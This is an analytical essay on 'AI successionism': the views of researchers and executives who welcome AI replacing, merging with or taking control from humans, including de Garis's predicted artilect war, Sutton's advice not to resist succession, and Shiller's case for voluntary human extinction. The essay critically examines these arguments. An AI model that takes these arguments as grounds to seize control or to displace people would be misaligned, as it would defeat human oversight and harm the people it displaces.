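# What AI scientists who welcome AI succession claim: replacement, merger, descendants and ceded control

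## What "succession" to AI means and who welcomes it

Succession to artificial intelligence (AI) means that AIs, or beings partly made of AI, take over the leading role in the world from humans. Much of the writing on it treats it as a danger to prevent. Some people, including several prominent AI scientists, think it would be good or at least acceptable. Journalists and critics now call them successionists, though not every critic likes the label. The term does not cover people who only expect succession, such as the many researchers who expect machines to overtake humans and dread it.

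"Succession" to AI could mean that humans die out or that they live on after giving up control, just as an heir usually takes the throne when the monarch dies but sometimes when the monarch abdicates. The successor may also be partly human. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Augmented humans are people whose abilities AI has extended. Sutton's prediction would therefore be correct if only machines were left on the planet, or if people with computers in their heads ran it.

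Outsiders' definitions are no more precise. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct. By that definition, a successionist could accept human extinction without wanting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity among milder successionists, citing Daniel Faggella, who argues for building an AI worthy of succeeding us. These successionists explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans, but their position still allows a digital species to replace humanity.

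### Four framings

Speakers frame succession in four main ways, each of which implies something about who survives, who holds power and how the successor is connected to us.

*Replacement* means that AIs take the place of biological humans, who cease to exist. *Merger* means that humans become partly or wholly machine, through implants, enhancement or uploading (copying or transferring a person's mind into a computer). The *descendant framing* presents AIs as humanity's children. *Ceded control* means that humans survive but no longer decide the course of the world.

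Replacement and merger can both end with no biological humans left, but they differ in where the successors come from. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of both ideas, distinguishes people who want future digital beings to be "extensions of us", transformed versions of existing humans, from those who would build AIs from scratch and let them displace us. The descendant framing is a different kind of idea because it describes a relationship without specifying what happens to humans. Children may support their parents in old age, ignore them or bury them, and a speaker who calls AIs our children could have any of these in mind.

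Ceded control recently got its own name. In November 2026 the technology commentator Michael Parekh reported in *AI: ‘Handoverism’* that people in Silicon Valley were using "handoverism" for the belief that people "will, or should," peacefully and voluntarily let AI take charge of what happens to them. This definition combines a forecast with a recommendation, and a person could easily hold one without the other.

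Much writing on AI uses "replacement" to mean the automation of jobs, so someone who tells a pollster that AI will "replace humans" may be thinking of jobs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of AI and dies out or is permanently powerless. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most of the tasks humans now perform, without ending or fundamentally reshaping civilisation. Even the boldest forecasters in the replacement camp expect humans to remain in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers. Replacement as successionists discuss it would fall under the paper's extinction doctrine,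 and so would ceded control.

### Who the speakers are

The idea has a long history among AI researchers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave it its best-known image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a 1994 essay that robots would inherit the Earth as our children. Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines and, with misgivings, sided with those who would build them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will merge with their technology. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, calls humanity a stepping stone towards greater complexity in the universe.

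Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has suggested that "legacy humans" might persist in a world of posthumans, meaning successors who come from us but are no longer human. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a machine through trial, error and reward, encourages people to "think positively" about succession. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, in July 2026 to work on an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

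Executives, founders and organisers have said similar things. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, thought that people should let digital minds take over and in 2015 accused Elon Musk, who disagreed, of "speciesism". Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink with the stated aim of helping humanity merge with AI. Torres reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues that humans can survive the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only by merging with machines, but does not count him as an AI successionist. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Faggella, a market researcher, organises discussion of what he calls a "worthy successor", including a 2025 symposium in New York.

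These people do not form a school, and it helps to consider the scientists separately from the rest. The scientists have mostly set out their views at length in books, essays and long interviews, so readers can check their claims and arguments. Executives have left less of a record. The line most often quoted from Page, that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, comes from *Life 3.0* (2017), in which the physicist Max Tegmark summarises Page's side of an argument. A pioneer of machine learning has some authority on whether superintelligence is possible but no particular authority on whether humans ought to make way for it, while a founder with capital can act on an opinion whether or not it is sound.

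Press coverage tends to group them all together. In a Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price called the camp the "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore covered the essay for the website Futurism under the headline *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which fits almost nobody on the list above. Kurzweil, for example, hopes to live for a very long time.

### Two senses of "human extinction"

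Many who look forward to a posthuman future also say they want to prevent human extinction. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres explains how both can be true by distinguishing two kinds of extinction. *Terminal extinction* happens if Homo sapiens disappears for good, whether or not it leaves successors. *Final extinction* happens if it also leaves no successors. If conscious AIs carry on after the last human dies, the extinction is terminal but not final.

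In a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. Someone who shares this view can sincerely say they oppose human extinction if they use "human" to include the artificial successors. If an asteroid threatened to wipe out our species before anyone had built such creatures, this person would have every reason to call it a catastrophe and vote for a mission to deflect it, because nobody would come after us. But if the creatures already existed and a government proposed that humans stop having children and leave the Earth to the creatures, the same person would vote in favour, even though Homo sapiens would end just as surely.

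Some philosophers do use the word that way. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) points out that many futurists count any successors we might have, even wholly non-biological ones, as humanity, and that some add a condition, such as that the successors have a moral status comparable to ours. On this account, the sentence "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker says what "human" covers. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns likewise finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what the word means.

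Torres also accuses Silicon Valley's futurists of exploiting the ambiguity to get ordinary listeners to support a cause they would reject if they understood it. The distinction holds whether or not Torres is right about their motives. A philosopher who defines "human" broadly on the first page of a paper is not hiding the meaning, but a listener who hears only the slogan may still be misled.

Some people neither want terminal extinction nor oppose it. Torres calls this position "extinction neutralism" and gives as an example Goertzel's view of legacy humans, that it matters little whether they persist. Torres argues that this is equivalent in practice to wanting humans gone, because posthumans would have no reason to spend resources on a useless species. Torres may well be right, but the argument depends on a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and someone who expects them to be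 kinder has not endorsed anyone's extinction.

### Five questions to ask of a statement

The extinction distinction clarifies only one thing that a statement about succession can leave vague. The answers to five questions cover most of what a speaker is committed to. Do biological humans continue to exist? Who holds power? What connects the successor to us? Is the speaker predicting succession, saying it is permissible, or wishing for it? Must the people affected agree to it?

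Ceded control means that humans have no say in large decisions, though they could still keep their lives, homes and pleasures. Power does not have to pass to a single machine. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton opposes calls for centralised control of AI and prefers decentralised cooperation, with authority spread across many levels.

The tie between humans and their successor can be as close as personal identity, if an uploaded mind really is the person who was uploaded, or as distant as a shared origin on Earth. One researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive, since AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. How much consolation a tie offers depends on what people hoped to preserve. Libraries also preserve human text, but few people would say humanity had survived if only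 its libraries remained.

Readers most often misread the speaker's attitude. A speaker may predict that succession will happen, consider it acceptable, or want it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big labs and expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," the builder said, adding that it was still much better than everyone dying. The builder is predicting ceded control with some resignation, but a hostile critic could present the same outcome as something the builder wants.

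Consent is the question speakers most often pass over. Torres separates *going extinct*, the process, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. The same state follows whether everyone freely chooses to have no children or machines kill everyone, but for many people the process makes all the difference. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Merger could be voluntary for each person, at least in principle, since those who want implants could have them and others could go without. Ceded control could not, because nobody can individually opt out of a world that AIs govern. Consent would then have to mean something like a vote, and an outvoted minority would live under the result.

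The table gives the answers that usually go with each framing. Individual speakers depart from them, sometimes within a single interview.

| | Replacement | Merger | Descendant framing | Ceded control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do biological humans go on existing?** | No | In part, or only those who decline the change | Left open | Yes |
| **Who holds power?** | AIs | Enhanced or uploaded people, perhaps alongside AIs | AIs, once they have "grown up" | AIs |
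| **What ties the successor to us?** | Often only that we built it, or that it carries on intelligence or consciousness | Identity: the successor is us, changed | Parentage: we made it and it learned from us | No kinship needed; the AI is a ruler or guardian |
| **Predicting, permitting or wishing?** | Permitting or wishing | Predicting and wishing | Permitting, with an appeal to feel proud | Predicting, often as the lesser evil |
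| **Must the people affected agree?** | Speakers seldom say | Usually yes for those who merge; unclear for the rest | Speakers seldom say | Sometimes, as a collective choice |

A recent post by Musk illustrates these questions. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collects reactions to the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, including those of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who took it to mean that we are building a successor species.

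Musk's post expresses approval, so it is more than a prediction. It suggests that our relationship to the superintelligence is that we start it up. He doesn't mention consent. The metaphor is less grim about our survival than Marcus's reading, because a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system, and it normally stays on the disk afterwards. Read literally, the metaphor fits ceded control at least as well as replacement, but one sentence isn't enough to tell whether Musk meant it literally.

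## The claim that AI should replace humans

Taken strictly, the replacement claim is that Homo sapiens should disappear and leave the world to AIs, and that this would be better than humans and AIs coexisting. Many similar statements are weaker. Someone can say that AIs will outrank humans, or that they could accept human extinction if AIs survived us, without saying that humans should disappear. The strict claim leaves open how humans would disappear.

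### Three routes to disappearance

AIs could kill everyone, or people could kill each other in a war over AI. Humans could lose a competition for land, energy and materials without anyone intending their deaths. Or people could have too few children to keep the species going, and the last humans could die of old age.

The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) explains that, roughly, the first is involuntary and the second is not. Extinction through losing a competition fits neither label well. If AI companies outbid households for land and electricity until few couples could afford a family, nobody would have killed anyone, but it would be odd to call the population decline voluntary.

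Dying out through childlessness would be slow. A birth rate that stayed below replacement level would eventually be enough, even if some people kept having children. Torres puts the smallest population that could sustain itself at between 150 and 40,000 people. If every generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would fall below 40,000 after 18 generations, or roughly five centuries. Any community that kept having large families during that time would stop the decline.

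De Garis expects people to be killed, and Shiller proposes that they stop having children. Sutton has said that AIs will compete with us, but not that humans will die as a result. In their best-known statements, Page, Faggella and Verdon don't say how AI would replace humans. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres contrasts this omission with the position of most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want humanity to end but insist that it end voluntarily. Torres argues that the accelerationist view is compatible with a violent takeover. The omission is fair to criticize, although a view can be compatible with violence without recommending it.

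### De Garis and the war over artilects

De Garis's 2005 book *The Artilect War* is the frankest account of how AI could replace humans by killing them. An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a godlike machine. In a later paper with the same title, de Garis describes artilects as having mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level and predicts that whether to build them will dominate global politics later this century. De Garis expects "Cosmists" to want to build artilects, "Terrans" to want to stop the Cosmists, and "Cyborgs" to want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.

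De Garis predicts that the Terrans will go to war to stop the Cosmists from gambling with the whole species, and that late twenty-first-century weapons will kill billions. If the Cosmists win, he thinks the artilects may exterminate the survivors, much as people kill insects. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he sees "no way out of a gigadeath artilect war" and admits that the prospect "terrifies me and keeps me awake at night".

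De Garis still sides with the Cosmists, who believe that creating a godlike being matters on the scale of the universe, while the survival of one species on one planet does not. But he takes the Terrans seriously too, and a 2001 draft of the book gives each side its own chapter. Readers know exactly what they would be accepting if they agreed with him, which is rare in this literature.

De Garis's case for inevitability is weaker. He thinks the rise of the artilects is probably unavoidable because economic and military pressure will be so great. He forecast in the essay that within ten to twenty years the world would spend hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-like computing, which is more than the world economy produces even now. If the pressure is smaller than he supposed, governments have more room to refuse, and the Cosmists need a better argument than that somebody will build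 artilects anyway.

### Sutton's 2023 talk

In his July 2023 Shanghai talk, "AI Succession", Sutton predicted that succession to AI is inevitable and recommended that "we should not resist" it. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) also reports the line that AI "could displace us from existence". According to Truthdig, Sutton described the change as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad".

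Both outlets attribute the line about displacement to Sutton, but he seems to have been quoting Moravec, whose 1999 book *Robot* contains a matching sentence. Moravec goes on to say that the prospect alarms him less than it does others because he regards the machines as our offspring. Sutton used the line in a talk in which he welcomed succession, so he can hardly disown it, but a quotation is weaker evidence of what he expects to happen to people than a statement in his own words would be.

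"Displace" in these lines could describe any of the three routes. The lines leave open whether anyone alive today would die of the change, how long it would take, and whether people could refuse. The advice not to resist would be reasonable if the change were like retirement, but terrible if it meant killing people.

In other talks, Sutton leans towards coexistence. At a Toronto conference the same year, he suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, and argued that humans and AIs could cooperate despite having different goals, as people already do. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton also called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said at the conference that there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed, saying he wanted to avoid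 dominance.

That reading of history is only partly reassuring. Humans have seldom set out to exterminate another species, but they have driven many extinct by hunting them for food and taking over their habitat. We can therefore infer little from the record about whether humans would survive a competition for resources, and Sutton does expect competition. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides from before computers beat the best human Go players in 2016, he wrote that AIs "will compete and cooperate with us" and proposed social, legal and political mechanisms to make this work out well. He added that "conventional humans" would inevitably become less important, and that the first step towards accepting this was to "lose your sense of entitlement". Humans could become less important and still survive.

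At other times Sutton has discussed human extinction directly. In a 2015 talk he imagined that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He told Jacobin that biological extinction is "not the point", since our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". More recently, in remarks that Landymore relays from the Wall Street Journal, he said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. In each case Sutton accepts human extinction under some condition but does not call for it, and the last statement rests on a very large assumption.

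### Shiller's argument for voluntary extinction

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, does ask for it, and he gives the most careful argument for doing so. It can be set out in six premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. We can fairly easily build these minds without human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
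3. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if our choice changes who those future beings are.
4. Human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and well-designed artificial lives could come much closer.
5. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures could turn them into well-being more efficiently than humans do.
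6. Humanity can die out in relative comfort, so the cost to living people is low.

Shiller concludes that once we can create artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the planet's resources to them. In a footnote, he calls it about equally plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth for the same reason.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and spends most of his effort on the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from the fact that most people think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for a modest economic gain. But a different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have different children, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would not have existed without the policy that heated it. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any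 of them worse off. Shiller reasons that if the policy is still wrong, it must be because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Passing up a much better future would then be wrong for the same reason.

He adds that we could hardly make policy if we counted only the harm our choices do to the future, because almost every large decision both harms and benefits it.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to bring about human extinction. He imagines people having artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation being much smaller than the last. He does not say that anyone should lose the right to have natural children, and he calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do" without insisting that it is a duty. These concessions make the proposal easier to accept but harder to carry out. If everyone keeps the right to have children,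 extinction depends on persuading people, and the plan fails if one large community remains unpersuaded for long enough.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection may give human life its depth. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures any imperfections that would benefit them, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by luck. The second is that we should perhaps improve humans instead. He doubts that this would be as easy as starting afresh, and adds that even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland. The third is that a world with humans in it may be more diverse. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, and that "a token number" of humans could live on in small communities if they were needed for diversity.

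That last concession matters more than its place in the paper suggests, because the species is not extinct if a token population of humans survives. The argument then supports a drastic reduction in human numbers rather than extinction. Even the most careful defender of replacement can therefore accept less than the strict claim.

Shiller also allows that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd should reject a premise. He suggests they could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could ever recognise them, hold that humans have some value nothing else could replace, or hold that we owe little to future generations.

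### Page, Faggella and Verdon

Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for treating "certain life forms as inferior just because" they consist of silicon rather than carbon, in the wording that Truthdig quotes. The argument is that what a mind is made of has no moral importance in itself, any more than skin colour does, and that digital minds could have everything that does matter. On this view, preferring humans to digital minds is a prejudice, and we should neither stop such minds nor enslave them. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human and liked humanity.

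Others shared Page's impatience. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that some AI researchers regard attachment to humans as a "mind virus", Landymore reports. Lanier thought that few people believed this but that they held very influential positions.

Musk could have answered Page better by pointing out that a ban on prejudice requires us to give equal weight to equal interests, and that humans have interests too. Someone who gives up racism must stop treating foreigners as inferior, but doesn't have to move out and give them the house. If digital minds are our moral equals, we may not enslave them, and they may not kill us or crowd us out. To argue from equality to replacement, Page would have to show that the digital minds' interests outweigh ours and that the two cannot both be met.

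Faggella tries to supply the first half. According to Vox, he told the New York symposium that conscious experience, and the moral value that comes with it, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel forms of bliss that we cannot imagine. He told the Wall Street Journal more crudely, in a line Landymore repeats, that the eternal locus of all moral value "will not be f*cking opposable thumbs".

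But a flame can pass to a second torch while the first keeps burning. Faggella's image supports building conscious AIs and letting them flourish, and it supports removing humans only if there is too little fuel for both. His formal definition of a worthy successor describes a handover of power and doesn't require removing humans either. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes him defining one as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that you would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to control the government and determine life's future path.

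Verdon's remark about the biological substrate is a weaker claim still, because a person can have no allegiance to biology without wanting to get rid of it. When someone asked him online whether the consciousness his movement hoped to preserve had to be human, he said that it did not, and that he was "personally working on transducing the light of consciousness to inorganic matter". In a podcast interview, he argued that people naturally favour their family, tribe, nation and then "team human", but that humans adapt badly to other planets, so some other form of life will spread into space. Truthdig, which collects these remarks, also quotes an issue of the movement's newsletter that answers "No" when asked whether the movement wants to get rid of humans, and calls human flourishing a core value. Torres suspects that such denials may be marketing. They may be, but they are consistent with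 Verdon's argument about space, which is about who will settle other planets and doesn't call for replacing humans on Earth.

Shiller's fifth premise matters because humans and artificial creatures would compete for the resources of one planet. His argument is weaker if AIs can live almost anywhere and humans can live only on Earth, because AIs could then leave the Earth to humans and give up only a tiny share of the resources available to them.

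### Can a better future make up for the loss of people alive now?

Whether AI should replace humans depends on how it would happen. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction is bad at least to the extent that it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will, and Torres finds that this includes most people who favour extinction. Anyone who defends replacing humans by killing them has to claim that later gains outweigh these harms.

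The claim that AI should replace humans could easily be based on the Total View, the philosophical position that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. That is over 10^48 times the roughly 8 × 10^9 people alive today. Someone who considers only total well-being could therefore justify killing everyone now to make that future very slightly more likely.

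Critics reply that this treats people as replaceable containers for happiness. They argue that the eight billion people now alive have a claim not to be killed, while nobody is wronged by never being created. The strongest reply to the critics is that we already limit ourselves for the sake of people who don't yet exist. But we do that through taxes and emission limits, and few would accept a climate policy that worked by killing the present generation. Shiller does not defend such a policy, since his principle applies only where living people would lose comparatively little.

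The objection has much less force against extinction through childlessness, because everyone alive would live out a full life. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process leading to it is bad, so it would not be bad if people freely chose to have no children. The philosopher Jan Narveson holds a view of this kind, but he also thinks that we have no duty to keep humanity going, since the people we fail to create lose nothing. By the same reasoning, we have no duty to create happy machines. Narveson's ethics therefore permits the extinction Shiller proposes but gives us no reason to bring it about.

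People who accept the Total View, which holds that more total happiness is better, have a reason to favor replacement. In the nineteenth century the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of all the happiness that would be lost. His objection would not apply if happier artificial creatures took our place. So Shiller has to combine some of Sidgwick's concern for future happiness with a firm limit on what living people must sacrifice.

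Whether the limit holds depends on Shiller's sixth premise. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if people knew humanity was about to end, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. Benatar, who otherwise opposes having children, worries that the last generation might be so miserable that having some more could be justified to ease the decline. Shiller replies that the last humans would have the company of each other and their artificial progeny. This addresses loneliness better than it addresses Scheffler's worry, which is about whether anyone will carry on what people care about. A cancer researcher might be content for an AI to finish the work, but someone who hoped to pass on a language or a family farm might not be.

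### Is there value that is not value to someone?

Samuel objects in Vox that successionists ask us to accept obliteration for the sake of a more valuable species without saying to whom it would be more valuable. Value, she writes, is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us". Her objection is strongest against Page's "next step in evolution", as quoted in Jacobin, and Sutton's "best universe". Evolution produces whatever survives and reproduces, including tapeworms, so being its next step is no reason to welcome AI as our successor. A universe has no wishes that humans could frustrate by holding it back.

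Shiller can accept everything Samuel says. If the creatures in Shiller's argument existed, their well-being would be good for them, just as ours is good for us, whether or not it pleased a cosmic observer. His dispute with Samuel is about partiality, or whether we may favour our own kind when we decide who will live in the future.

*Alignment and Succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends "a certain territoriality", on the grounds that people may protect their place in the universe and have goals without justifying them in "objective" language. One commenter replied that attachments can change, and that a person who had spent decades with an AI might come to want it as a descendant instead of biological children, out of ordinary affection and without any theory about the cosmos. This is a good answer to the view that only ideologues could welcome replacement, but it gives people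 whose affections have not changed no reason to accept replacement.

Shiller distrusts such attachments and compares them to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. But racism wrongs existing people by denying them what they are due, and the artificial creatures can't be wronged before anyone builds them. Similarly, couples aren't bigots for having a child of their own when they could have had a happier one by using a donor. Shiller's comparison has more force once the creatures exist, but by then it is an argument for treating them well.

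Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue differently from Samuel. In *Human Extinction and AI*, they claim that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them from extinction. If that value is absolute, nobody may trade it for more happiness elsewhere, which blocks Shiller's argument. But an AI that was sentient, conscious and rational would presumably have the same value, so their argument would protect such AIs too.

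### Do the AIs have to be conscious?

Shiller's argument requires AIs that can feel, by his first premise. Faggella's does too, because an AI that felt nothing would put out the flame he wants to preserve. Page's accusation of prejudice has the same requirement, since nobody can be prejudiced against a calculator in any sense that matters. The argument from ability doesn't require feeling. De Garis ranks artilects by their mental capacity, and Sutton's slides borrow a definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which a machine could satisfy without any inner life. But a world of unfeeling machines would contain no happiness, so it is hard to see what would make replacing humans with them worthwhile, whatever they achieved.

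Shiller admits he cannot prove that artificial consciousness is possible, and calls doubt about whether we could ever recognise it "very reasonable". His best argument is that we credit animals with experiences because they behave much as we do, through similar mental processes, and we could judge artificial minds by the same standard. This analogy with animals is weaker for AIs trained on human writing, because a language model, unlike a dog, has learned from many descriptions of pain and would describe it fluently whether or not it felt any.

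If we count only expected well-being, the case for replacement can survive uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious. Suppose that artificial lives have a probability *p* of being conscious and, if conscious, would contain *k* times as much well-being as the human lives they replaced. Replacement then produces more expected well-being than an all-human future when *p* × *k* is greater than 1. If the artificial lives would contain twice as much well-being, we would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that they were conscious. If they would contain 10^48 times as much, almost any probability would be enough.

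That calculation leaves out the option of building the AIs, living beside them and trying to find out whether they feel anything before deciding whether they should replace us. Shiller's slow decline would leave generations to do this and to change course if we found that they felt nothing, but de Garis's war would not.

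## The claim that humans will merge with AI

People who expect humans to merge with AI hope to avoid the choice between keeping humans and replacing them, because humans would become the machines, or part of them. Kurzweil said in TWiT's *Beyond AGI* that "it won't be us versus AI," because merging will make us much more intelligent too.

Whether merger would fulfill this promise depends on what the speaker means by "merger". The word covers everything from carrying a phone to copying a brain into a computer and discarding the original, and some of these preserve far more of the person than others.

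### Four things that people call merger

The mildest form of merger is everyday reliance on AI. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that the merge had already begun, since phones were telling us what to do and search engines were deciding what we think. He added that it could later involve electrodes in our brains, or that we might all become "really close friends with a chatbot". Someone who relies on AI remains a whole person. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the mind of a man with Alzheimer's disease if he consults it as readily as other people consult their memory, and a phone might qualify on the same grounds. But the man would survive losing the notebook, even if he lost some of his memory with it.

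A brain implant reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it, and leaves the brain in place. Neuralink's implant lets paralysed people move a cursor by thinking about it, and like a hearing aid, it doesn't replace the person who uses it. Whether the person has been replaced is in doubt only if the machine does nearly all of the thinking. Sutton's "augmented humans" could be people with implants or people who use very advanced phones.

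In gradual replacement, devices take over the brain's work piece by piece until no living brain tissue remains. The person keeps their mental functions and perhaps an unbroken stream of experience.

Uploading keeps at most a person's pattern, meaning their memories, character and ways of thinking. The scan might destroy the brain, or it might leave the original person alive in the old body.

### Moravec's operation

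The best-known description of merger, from Moravec's *Mind Children*, combines gradual replacement with uploading. Moravec retells it in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book. His motive was partly envy. He looked forward to exploring the universe for aeons and did not want to spend them "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries to him in baby talk. He thought that genetic engineering would not help enough, because a superhuman made of protein would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", and that moving a human brain into a robot body would not help enough either, because the brain's fixed intelligence was the biggest handicap.

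Moravec imagined a way to move the mind out of the brain. The patient stays awake, with only the skull anaesthetised. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand on the brain. Microscopic instruments cover the hand, and a cable connects it to a computer. The hand scans the first few millimetres of tissue, maps their chemistry and records the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that simulates the layer. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly.

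The patient then tests the simulation by holding down a button, which makes electrodes override the tissue and feed the simulation's signals to the rest of the brain. They press and release the button until they are satisfied that they feel no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent and cuts out the cells that no longer do anything. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer.

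Eventually the skull is empty, although the patient has never lost their train of thought. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient opens their eyes in a new body in the style, colour and material they chose.

The button makes the story persuasive because the patient seems to check at every stage that nothing has gone missing. The test can reveal an inaccurate simulation, but it can't show that an accurate one produces any experience. The brain produces the patient's report of feeling no difference, so if the simulation sends the same signals as the tissue, the patient will give that report whether or not some experience has gone.

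Moravec also estimated when the computer would be ready. Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain, he calculated that it would need to run ten trillion instructions per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. Supercomputers reached roughly that speed in the early 2000s and graphics cards for video games did so before 2020, both earlier than he expected. Yet no surgeon could perform even the first layer of the operation today, because nobody can measure living brain tissue in anything like the detail it requires.

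The less famous second half of Moravec's account matters more to the question of who survives. The uploaded patient speeds up their thinking a thousandfold. To cope, they rewrite themselves to be less easily bored and enlarge their memory. They make backup copies, send themselves between planets by laser and merge the memories of copies that have had separate adventures. Different people can merge memories too, and Moravec expects the temptation to swap to be overwhelming, since somebody else will often have better skills. "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences," he writes, and ideas such as death and identity will lose their present meaning.

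Moravec looked for a process that would give us the advantages of machines "without loss of personal identity". By his own account, the operation only postpones that loss, so it wouldn't let anyone live forever as themselves. He doesn't mind, and points out that we already pick up skills and attitudes from each other throughout life.

### Kurzweil's forecast and where it stands

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that nanotechnology will let us extend our brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving us millions of times the computing power that biology gave us. He calls this the Singularity and expects it around 2045. According to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he told an audience at MIT that in the 2030s robots the size of molecules would enter our brains through the capillaries and connect them to the cloud. Publishers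 Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* notes that he also thinks it may one day be possible to transfer a person's memories and personality to a digital medium, but the merger he forecasts doesn't depend on that.

His main evidence is the falling price of computing. He calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the book as it had in 2005. Many critics thought his prediction that AI would match humans by 2029 was wild when he made it, but it no longer seems wild to them.

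The brain half of the forecast is much further behind. The implant that Neuralink put into its first patient in 2024 had 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. In September 2026 Kurzweil joined Subsense, a four-year-old startup that wants to connect brains to computers using nanoparticles that people snort. Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) quotes him saying that the ultimate aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain. Snorting nanoparticles would avoid surgery, which he told TWiT that merger won't require, but a nanoparticle is very different from a layer of extra neurons. Cheaper chips don't by themselves make it easier to get a device safely into the brain and have it exchange signals with billions of cells.

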